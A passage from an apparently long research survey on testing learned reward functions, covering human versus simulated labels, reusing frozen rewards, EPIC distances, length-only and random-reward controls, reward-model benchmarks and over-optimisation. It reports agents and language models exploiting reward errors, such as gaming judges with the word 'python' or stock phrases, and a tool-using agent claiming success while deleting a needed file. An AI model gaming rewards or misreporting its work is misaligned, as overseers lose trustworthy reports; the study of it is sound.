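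Other recent experiments found smaller differences between human and simulated labels. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones, but on one Walker2d dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Two of the robot-arm tasks have the same simulated score and the same spread, which may be a copying error.

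These agents learned from fixed recordings, so without a constant-reward run, a small gap could also mean that the reward hardly mattered.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had eight participants rate single clips instead of comparing pairs. Its method did only slightly worse with their ratings than with simulated ones. The clips came from a fixed dataset, so this experiment didn't test whether people can guide an agent while it learns.

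Comparisons between human and simulated labels also depend partly on how researchers instruct the people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained participants to compare clips by either summed reward or regret, the measure of bad decisions described earlier. When the learning method assumed regret, answers from people trained on regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than answers from an untrained group. Results were comparatively poor when both the training and the learning method used summed reward.

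### How to run the check

The researcher should first list what the judge sees, what the reward network receives and what the policy receives. The researcher should then mask any displays of score, lives or speed for the reward network and the policy, using the same mask on demonstrations and new experience. A second run without the mask shows how much the displays helped. It also helps to fit a linear or quadratic reward to the same comparisons. If the agent does as well with this simpler reward as with the neural network's, the testbed can't show that the method would learn a more complicated goal.

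To test the effect of irrelevant inputs, the researcher can add 5, 50 and 500 noise inputs, again including a run on the true reward to check whether the task itself has become harder. Random noise is a mild test because it is unrelated to success. Inputs that correlate with success without causing it are more dangerous, and the way to expose them is to change the environment.

The next control is to hide part of the state from the simulated judge but still compute the score from the full state. In the robot tasks, the researcher could restore the torque penalty to the score but leave it out of the judge's calculation. In a manipulation task, whenever the arm blocks the camera's view of an object, the judge could estimate the object's position from when it was last visible. The researcher should plot the judge's estimated return and the true return throughout training. If the estimate rises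 while the true return falls, the agent is learning behavior that looks better to the judge but does the task worse.

The researcher can then replace the perfect judge with B-Pref's imperfect ones, including judges that make mistakes 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and finally with people. Human and simulated judges should label the same pairs, and training should use the same number of labels from each. People should not see the true return, and they should be able to answer "tie" or "can't tell". The share of "can't tell" answers directly measures how visible the goal is.

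A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can label more pairs than people can. If it receives only the clips and a task description, it must recognise success from what is visible, unlike a judge that reads the true reward. Its mistakes may still differ from people's, so the researcher should first have people label a sample of the same pairs and report how often the model agrees with them.

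An agent trained on human labels can score lower than one trained on simulated labels even when learning succeeded, because the people may have wanted something that the true reward doesn't measure. To check this, people who gave no training labels can compare the two agents' final behaviour. If they prefer the agent with the lower score, the true reward is a poor measure of the task.

Human trials are usually too small to support firm conclusions. Shin and colleagues' maze experiment had six participants, and the studies above that recruited their own judges for robot tasks had between four and eight. With so few people, one careless or unusually skilled judge can change the result. The researcher should train a separate reward for each person who gave enough labels, repeat the training several times, and report the variation between people separately from the variation between runs.

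## Reuse the learned reward in a changed environment

People who approve of an agent's behaviour have judged only what the agent did, so the learned reward may still be badly wrong about everything else. This does no harm while the environment stays the same, but a major reason to learn a reward instead of copying a policy is to use it in a new environment.

### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Brown and colleagues use a small example in their theory for D-REX to prove that a learned reward can produce the best policy and still leave out most of what matters. An agent has three actions, each leading to a different outcome. The true values below are illustrative.

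| Outcome | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0 |
| Third | −10 | 0 |

Under either reward, the agent should choose the first outcome, so the learned reward gets a perfect normalised score. Now suppose the first outcome becomes unavailable. The true reward is higher for the second outcome than for the third, but the learned reward is the same for both. An agent that picks between them at random earns −4.55 on average.

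*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a worse case, in which the learned reward ranks the third outcome above the second, so the agent would choose the disaster every time.

Ranking all three outcomes would help, because the learned reward would have to put the second above the third. Brown and colleagues estimate that each random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would remove more than 99% of them. Their estimate depends on strong simplifying assumptions, and they acknowledge that nobody can sample comparisons that way in practice. If an agent always chooses the first outcome, the judge has no other outcomes to compare it with.

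A learned reward can also rank outcomes correctly but get the sizes of their rewards wrong. For example, three outcomes might have learned rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.4, which is the correct order. If the agent can take an even gamble between the first and third outcomes, the gamble's expected learned reward is 0.7, which is higher than the second outcome's 0.5, but its expected true reward is −4.5.

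Some differences between rewards are harmless. Gleave and colleagues treat two rewards R and R′ as equivalent if

R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, λ a positive number and Φ any bounded function of the state. The extra terms, called potential shaping, give credit for moving to states where Φ is higher and take it back for leaving them. Over a long discounted run they add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so they never change which policy is best. Any other added term changes the best policy for some reward in some environment. To recover a reward therefore means to recover it up to scale and shaping.

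Four tests of recovery follow, roughly from the least to the most demanding.

| Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Predict comparisons kept out of training | Errors in situations that the comparisons don't cover |
| Freeze the reward and train a new agent on it | Errors that don't affect the best policy in this environment |
| Do the same with different starts, dynamics or layout | Errors that this particular change doesn't expose |
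| Compare the learned and true rewards directly | Errors on transitions outside the sample |

### Predicting held-out comparisons

The easiest test of a learned reward is to check how often it predicts the judge's choice on new pairs of recordings. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that high accuracy on this test can be weak evidence that the reward is correct. They recorded an expert policy acting at random between 0% and 100% of the time, and a simulated judge compared 52,326 pairs of recordings. They then froze the learned reward and trained agents on it.

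| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding (bring food to a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failing agent earned a higher total under the learned reward than the agent trained on the true reward did (45.0 against 3.4 on Reacher), so poor policy training doesn't explain the failures.

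In the Reacher recordings, speed and reward had a slight positive correlation, and the agent folded its arm and spun far faster than anything in the recordings. In the feeding task, the spoon usually approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference in position instead of a smaller distance, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the person's head.

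The new pairs came from the same mix of expert and random behaviour as the training pairs, so they contained few such cases. They may also have been easy, because about 84% of the training pairs compared behaviour from different levels of randomness, assuming each of the six levels had the same number of recordings.

Accuracy was a poor guide even for choosing between learned rewards. Some with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

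A low average error offers little protection. Suppose a learned reward is correct except in one state, where it is 10 points too high, and that this state makes up one in 10,000 recorded steps. The average error is 0.001 points per step, but an agent that finds the state and stays there for 1,000 steps receives 10,000 more points than it should.

Tien and colleagues also found a problem that training on the true reward can't reveal. When they hid the food from both the reward network and the policy in the feeding task, an agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time. With a learned reward, success fell from 97% to 4%. The policy could succeed without seeing the food, but the reward network couldn't learn that spilling it was bad.

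### Training a new agent on the frozen reward

Many methods train the reward and the policy together, so the reward only has to be accurate for the current policy's behaviour. A new agent starts with different behaviour and may encounter errors in the reward that the first agent never did.

Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways: by regression on the true reward's values, from a simulated judge's comparisons, and with two versions of AIRL, the GAIL-like method described earlier. They then trained new agents on each frozen reward, nine times per condition, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives true returns, where values closer to zero are better.

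| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | none | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | none | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | not reported | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, reward for states | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, reward for states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own policies did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, so AIRL would have passed under the usual protocol. But new agents trained on AIRL's rewards did very badly in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves AIRL's own policy made, but not for the moves an agent makes when learning from scratch.

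Ibarz and colleagues ran this test on nine Atari games. For each game, they froze the learned reward from their most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than the original ones, even though a finished reward should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed, so they were maximising the learned reward by exploiting its errors. Human mistakes can't have caused those errors, because the labels came from a simulated judge.

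The endless rallies in Pong, described earlier, arose for a similar reason. The agent's behaviour moved away from what Christiano and colleagues' simulated judge had been shown at the start of training.

A new agent can also perform badly when the learned reward is good. In Tien and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment with the largest dataset, a new agent trained on the learned reward had a true return of 1,237, compared with 3,447 for an agent trained on the true reward. The learned reward still ranked the two agents correctly, giving 816 points to the better one and 191 to the worse, so policy training was at fault. Tien and colleagues attribute the learned reward's success on this task to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

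### Changing the starts, dynamics or layout

A test of the learned reward has to train a new agent after the environment changes. In PointMaze, the reward learned from comparisons was good enough to train a successful agent after the wall was moved, even though policies trained in the original maze run straight into it. Moving objects in front of a finished policy, as in the check for memorised actions, can't show that the reward still works, and the policy's failure might be mistaken for a failure of reward learning.

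Changing the starting state can expose a learned reward that is tied to the wrong thing, such as the expert's usual action. In the InitShift task described earlier, Freire and colleagues found that methods that learned a reward for states and actions did worse than random, while those that learned one for states alone did about as well as random. A reward for states alone can't favour the expert's usual action.

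In InitShift, preference learning learned its reward on the new branch, so its success there doesn't show that the reward can be reused. A proper test of reuse would involve learning the reward from comparisons on the expert's branch, freezing it, and then moving the start. Without comparisons from the new branch, a preference learner would face the same ambiguity as the other methods.

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built a suite for testing one change at a time. A robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace. All demonstrations of a task start from one fixed arrangement, and the test versions vary something else:

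- "Jitter" shifts the robot and objects by up to 5% of the possible range.
- "Layout" places them at random.
- "Colour" and "Shape" change the blocks' appearance.
- "CountPlus" changes the number of blocks.
- "Dynamics" alters friction and motor strength.

If a method fails on the Jitter version, that suggests it memorised actions. If it fails only on the Colour version, in a task where colour is irrelevant, that suggests it mistook colour for part of the goal. Toyer and colleagues chose demonstrations that rule out such obvious misreadings, so a person who watched the demonstrations could complete the test versions. They also made every episode in a version the same length so that episode length wouldn't reveal the goal.

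Cloning and GAIL both overfitted heavily to the demonstrated arrangement. Randomly altering the training images, a common remedy, made the policies robust to small visual changes but not to changes that required different behaviour. These experiments tested only finished policies, so they don't show whether GAIL's policy or its learned signal caused the failures. To test a reward with MAGICAL, a researcher would have to train a new agent on it in each test version.

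#### Passing the test with the wrong reward

A learned reward can still work after the environment changes even if it computes the wrong thing. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied a gridworld with a goal block in one of two corners, where the true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. They trained a network directly on the true reward values for an expert's moves, which should be easier than learning from comparisons.

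The network's output depended almost entirely on the screen after each move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. This shortcut works because the agent covers the block when it reaches it. They confirmed the guess with hand-made screens. When they removed the block, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block and the agent covered only one, the output was close to 0.

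Michaud and colleagues then trained new agents in a world with goals in both corners. The learned reward's values were very different from the true ones there, but the agents did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Covering a goal still gave a reward of about 0, and every other position gave slightly less. They point out that a different change would be disastrous. If the world contained an object that deleted all goal blocks, an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object.

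Their Atari experiments show why a reuse test needs a run on the true reward. In Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the displayed score, which changes at the moment the agent earns a point. (In Breakout, the display changes one step later, so the network had to rely on the ball.) When they hid the Seaquest score, the return fell from 712 to 540 for agents training on the frozen reward, and from 1,746 to 934 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents using the learned reward therefore earned 58% of the true-reward return without the display, compared with 41% with it. Without the true-reward runs, the drop from 712 to 540 would have looked like damage from the missing display.

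### Comparing the reward functions directly

When the true reward is available, a researcher can compare the two functions without training any agent. Gleave and colleagues' method for this is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has three steps:

1. Choose a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Gleave and colleagues call this the coverage distribution.
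2. Remove potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

   where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any shaping terms in R(s, a, s′) cancel against the same terms in the average.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two results over the chosen transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

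The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. In the three-outcome example, step 2 only subtracts a constant, because the reward depends only on the outcome. If the sample contains all three outcomes equally often, the correlation between (1, 0.9, −10) and (1, 0, 0) is about 0.51 and the distance about 0.50. If the sample leaves out the third outcome, the correlation is 1 and the distance 0. EPIC can therefore reveal the error that the perfect score did not, but only if the sample includes the disastrous third outcome.

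EPIC can also distinguish rewards that a deterministic testbed can't. Gleave and colleagues found an EPIC distance of 0.27 between two gridworld rewards that have the same best policy if every move works. If the agent can slip, the best policies differ because one of the rewards favours a detour around a cliff.

#### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved a bound on the return lost by training on the wrong reward. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the loss is at most

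16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is the largest ratio of how often either reward's best policy makes a transition to how often the sample contains it. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 200 points. With ‖R‖ = 1, the bound is 1,600KD, so it is informative only if KD is below 0.125. When K is 100, because the agent often goes where the sample rarely does, the distance has to be below 0.00125.

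To show the danger of poor coverage, Gleave and colleagues designed a PointMaze reward called Mirage. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Agents trained on it got a very poor return of −30.4. Yet its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on a random policy's transitions and 0.00005 on an expert's, compared with 0.397 on those of a mixture of the two policies, which got around the wall and then wandered.

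Tien and colleagues found the same problem with rewards that nobody had deliberately made misleading. In the feeding task, on the recordings used for reward learning, a reward learned from noisy labels had a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). The order reversed on the states that agents reached in training (0.164 against 0.130), so a researcher who measured EPIC only on the original recordings would have picked the wrong reward.

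Step 2 has been controversial because it pairs states at random, including states that no action connects. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. Gleave and colleagues include these impossible transitions deliberately, since some may become possible in another environment. This reasoning is more convincing when a transition is blocked by a wall that might move than when it would require a robot to teleport.

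*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's general type is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee that the agent loses only a small share of the achievable return. For example, two rewards that share enormous values on impossible transitions but are exact opposites on the possible ones correlate almost perfectly, yet lead to opposite behaviour. This doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues' bound, because the enormous values make ‖R‖ large and the bound loose. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) examines comparisons based on only a few transitions.

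EPIC's main practical limit is that it needs a true reward. Where none exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards and trusting those that agree. Agreement is weaker evidence, since rewards learned from the same recordings could share the same mistake. To use hand-made inputs like those of Michaud and colleagues, a person only needs to know what the correct output should be.

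### Wrong reward or wrong policy

An agent can pursue the wrong goal even with a perfect reward. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent has to collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that agents can confuse getting the coin with running to the right. If someone moves the coin, such an agent may run past it. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the reward was correct throughout training, but the policy learned a behaviour that was only correlated with it.

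A learned reward can have the same flaw. If every comparison comes from levels with the coin on the right, a reward for reaching the right-hand end fits them as well as a reward for the coin. The agent's behaviour looks the same whether the reward or the policy is wrong. Correcting the reward requires new judgments about levels where the coin is elsewhere, but correcting the policy may require only more varied training on the existing reward.

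To tell them apart, the researcher can move the coin, run the old policy, and then train a new agent on the frozen reward in the changed environment. An expert's run provides a reference.

| Result after the change | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The old policy fails and the new agent succeeds | The old policy |
| The new agent fails, and its learned return is higher than the expert's | The learned reward |
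| The new agent fails, and its learned return is lower than the expert's | The new agent's training |

The last row isn't conclusive, because a reward can be right about the expert and still be wrong elsewhere in a way that misleads training. The old policy and the reward can also both be wrong. The new agent's success doesn't make the old policy safe to use after such a change.

### Rewards that people keep correcting

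One objection to freezing the reward is that many methods were never meant to work without continued feedback. Christiano and colleagues ask for labels throughout training because the agent keeps reaching new situations. If it finds a loophole, clips of it soon appear among the comparisons, and the judge prefers the alternatives. Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent persistently exploited the reward only when they froze it, and they conclude that continued feedback was effective against this exploitation in Atari.

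The objection is valid if a team claims only that it can train an agent with judges available throughout. A failure with a frozen reward doesn't refute that claim. The fair test is whether the agent trained with continuing feedback behaves well. But such a team hasn't shown that it recovered the reward, or that anyone else can use the reward without the judges.

Continuing feedback also has drawbacks that a final score doesn't show. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. Such a drop is harmless in Atari but might not be on a real robot. Feedback also corrects an exploit only if the judge can recognise it, and a judge who sees only part of the state may not. Reward models for text can fail in a similar way when training optimises too strongly against them.

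Penalising the agent for straying from the recorded behaviour did not make up for the lack of new labels when Tien and colleagues tried it. Performance got even worse, because the agent exploited the penalty as well.

For a method that relies on continuing feedback, a fairer reuse test allows new comparisons after the environment changes but counts them. The researcher starts one learner with the old reward and another with a fresh reward network, then gives both 100, 300 and then 1,000 comparisons from the changed environment. The old reward carried over something useful if its learner reaches a given score with far fewer comparisons, whereas if both learners need as many, the method learned the task again.

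### How to run the check

The researcher should freeze the reward from every training run, not only the best one, and train several new agents on each reward. Using a second training algorithm also helps, since it may find different loopholes. Each plot should show both the learned return and the true return. If there is no true reward, people who gave no training labels can judge the new agents.

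The new environment should break a specific coincidence in the training data. For example, if the spoon always came from the front, some episodes should start with it behind the head. If one outcome was always available, the researcher should remove it. Random variation may never produce these cases, and a reward can pass many easy changes, as the goal-block shortcut did with two goals. To help decide which coincidence to break, the researcher can check which inputs the reward responds to and test it on hand-made states.

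In every changed environment, the researcher should also train agents on the true reward, to check that the task is still possible, and on a trivial reward, to check that agents can't succeed without a meaningful one. The transitions used to compute the EPIC distance should come from the new agents' training as well as from experts and random behaviour. The researcher should report the distance for each source separately, because an average could hide a large error in the states where the new agents end up.

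## Apply the checks to language models

A language model that answers a prompt is an agent too. Its state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, each action adds a token, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Most of the features in the earlier checks have a counterpart in this setting.

| Feature of a testbed | Counterpart in single answers | What can inflate the score |
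|---|---|---|
| Informative endings | Answers differ in length | A judge's liking for longer answers |
| Good recorded data | The pretrained model already writes good answers | Ability the model had before training |
| Determinism | Adding a token always gives the same text | Memorised answers to test questions |
| Short horizon | One decision with one reward at the end | No consequences that arrive later |
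| Legible goal | The judge sees the whole answer | Goals that a reader can recognise quickly |

A 500-token answer resembles a 500-step episode, but training usually treats it as one decision. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and each answer gets a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, all divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers earns 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Exploration vs Exploitation*).

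The pretrained model serves the same role as expert recordings in offline learning. Many training methods also penalise the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. Like the survival instinct, this penalty keeps the model close to behaviour that is already good, so a model trained on a poor reward can still score well.

The comparison fails on legibility, because a judge can read every word of an answer without being able to tell whether it is true. A rater may not have time to check a long proof or a software patch, and may then go by length, confidence or layout. Automated judges have a similar problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

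### Rewarding length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran a trivial-reward control on preference learning for text. They started from Llama models with 7 billion parameters that already had supervised training. They fitted Bradley-Terry reward models to three sets of preferences and trained on them with PPO and a KL penalty. In the control, they replaced the reward model with

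R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

where L is a target length. With L = 156 tokens, a 100-token answer earns 0.64 and a 156-token answer earns 1, whatever they say.

Twelve simulated annotators, built on commercial language models, compared the results with the starting model's answers on 500 held-out prompts per task. The table gives win rates and, in brackets, average answer lengths in tokens.

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
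|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | Human raters | Upvotes | Generated by a model |
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight starting-model answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward recovered six of the eight points gained on web questions and slightly beat the learned reward on the other two tasks. These win rates are therefore no evidence that the reward models learned anything beyond length.

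Longer answers alone don't explain the scores, though. On web questions and dialogue, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than length training did but hardly improved the scores. Removing the KL penalty also eliminated most of the gain on dialogue. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers with more description. If so, much of the improvement came from the starting model's existing ability to write well.

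The reward models had learned from the preference data to favor longer answers. On web questions, always choosing the longer answer predicts 55.7% of the preferences, and the reward model predicted only 61.5%. To measure how much of the improvement in reward came from anything other than length, Singhal and colleagues compared answers from before and after training whose lengths fell within the same 20-token band. Only 2% of the improvement remained on web questions, compared with 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions. The 2% is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which left more overlap in length, the figure was 15%.

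Even when a length reward matches the learned reward, the votes may still contain other information. On technical questions, Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat those of the model trained on the ordinary reward in 57% of comparisons. On web questions, the same balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance.

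### Random rewards in mathematics

Most random-reward experiments come from research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. This method involves no preferences or learned reward, so the results are not direct evidence about preference learning. They show how much a pretrained model can improve when the reward contains no information.

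Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions.

| What earned a reward | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | |
| The correct answer | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 |
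| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 63.2% | 13.8 |

Uninformative rewards gave little or no improvement on models from the Llama and OLMo families, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers before reward training. It did so in 65% of them, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python, without reward training, raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

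It is less clear why rewarding answers at random should strengthen a useful habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much training can change a token's probability in one round. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but one at 0.85 never reaches its limit of 1.02 because a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping may therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Chen and colleagues dispute this. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without it. Shao and colleagues also saw accuracy rise or fall by chance in runs without clipping.

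### Memorised questions or existing ability

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of questions, Qwen completed none and correctly answered 2%.

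Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable, with small gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise found little or no improvement on LiveMathBench with uninformative rewards.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains. But besides using fresh questions, their arithmetic test requires long decimal answers and gives partial credit for close ones. A habit that helps on MATH-500 might be useless on the arithmetic test even if the model had memorised nothing.

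A model can also be good at a task before reward training without having seen the test questions. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) identifies two sets of reasoning puzzles on which Qwen and Llama models do well with no sign of contamination. Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also helped a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. But they also report that both the base model and the stronger model showed contamination on MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule out memorisation.

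Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit because random rewards harm them less. If c of G answers are correct, random rewards lower those answers' total advantage by an average of c(G − c)/G from what it should have been. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when 2 are correct, so this formula alone can't explain why weak models gain less.

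Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training and trained each on newly generated arithmetic word problems. The version from the end of ordinary pretraining started at 2.5%. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. After a little more training on carefully selected text, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

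To rule out differences in the answers, Mao and colleagues trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained more from the answers, whichever version had written them (4.5 points against 0.6, and 13.7 against 2.9). They also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One of 32 runs still went from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

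New questions prevent a model from recalling answers, but the selected text may still have made it familiar with the type of problem. Four of eight runs produced most of the 26.8-point average gain, and across 12 later versions of the model, the average effect of random rewards ranged from an 11.8-point loss to that 26.8-point gain. Because results vary this much, a single failed random-reward run is weak evidence that a model needs informative feedback.

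### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Reward-model benchmarks run the earlier held-out comparison test on text. *RewardBench* (2024) uses chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from new human prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and their scores correlate highly with performance in later use. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most of its 1,865 cases have one good answer and three rejected ones. This format alone could account for much of the drop. A reward model that ranks the good answer above any given rejected one 90% of the time, with independent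 errors, ranks it first among four only 73% of the time. A high correlation across many reward models also doesn't guarantee that the benchmark can distinguish the best ones.

Accuracy is an imperfect guide because it depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, whereas training also depends on how much higher. A derivation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this precise. Leaving out the KL penalty and a constant factor, the probability π(y) of an answer y grows at the rate

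π(y)² [r(y) − V] − π(y) Σ π(y′)² [r(y′) − V]

where r(y) is its reward, V is the policy's current average reward, and the sum covers all possible answers y′. Suppose there are two answers, each with a probability of one half. If the reward model gives them 1 and 0, the better answer grows at a rate of 0.125. If it gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the rate is 0.0025. Both reward models are 100% accurate, but learning starts 50 times more slowly with the second. GRPO removes this particular difference because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

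The squared probability also matters, because a policy that almost never writes the best answer learns it slowly even when that answer's reward is high. The same reward model can therefore suit one language model better than another. Benchmark pairs also come from other models, and training may lead the policy to write answers unlike any of them. Tien and colleagues found the same weakness with held-out robot recordings.

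### Over-optimisation against a gold judge

To see what happens as training pushes harder on a reward model, researchers need a true reward to compare it with. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) created one by treating a fixed "gold" reward model as the judge. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and a policy trained on them. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve fits

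gold score = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. Take α = 1 and β = 0.4 as an illustration. The gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back at its starting value at about 148. Changing the size of the reward model altered only β, so the researchers could predict where the peak would be.

The gold judge has the usual limits of a simulated judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and fitted the formula to them using GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and might have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers lower, can reduce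 the problem.

Gupta and Joshi's survey helps explain why a judge with few errors can still ruin training. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, at random. The difference in expected reward between a correct and a wrong answer is then 1 − a − b, which is zero for a judge that decides by coin toss. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the difference is half what a perfect judge would give, and training mostly slows down.

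Errors that the policy can trigger are far more dangerous. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grading program accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. In another case, a judge rewarded phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The flaw would barely affect scores on a benchmark with few such answers. Averaging over several judges may not help much. The survey cites nine leading language-model judges whose errors overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes.

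### Agents that use tools

The comparison with a single decision fails when a language model works as an agent that searches the web, edits files and runs programs. Its actions change things outside the text, and the same command can give different results on different days. Some consequences appear long after the action. Suppose a coding agent makes 50 tool calls, fixes the reported bug and deletes a file that another program needs. If the run is rewarded as a success, GRPO gives the deletion the same credit as the fix.

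Success is also harder to see. The agent may report in its final message that the work is done, while the evidence is in files and logs that the judge hasn't opened. Lang and colleagues analysed this problem of hidden errors, but here there are more places where the judge can miss one.

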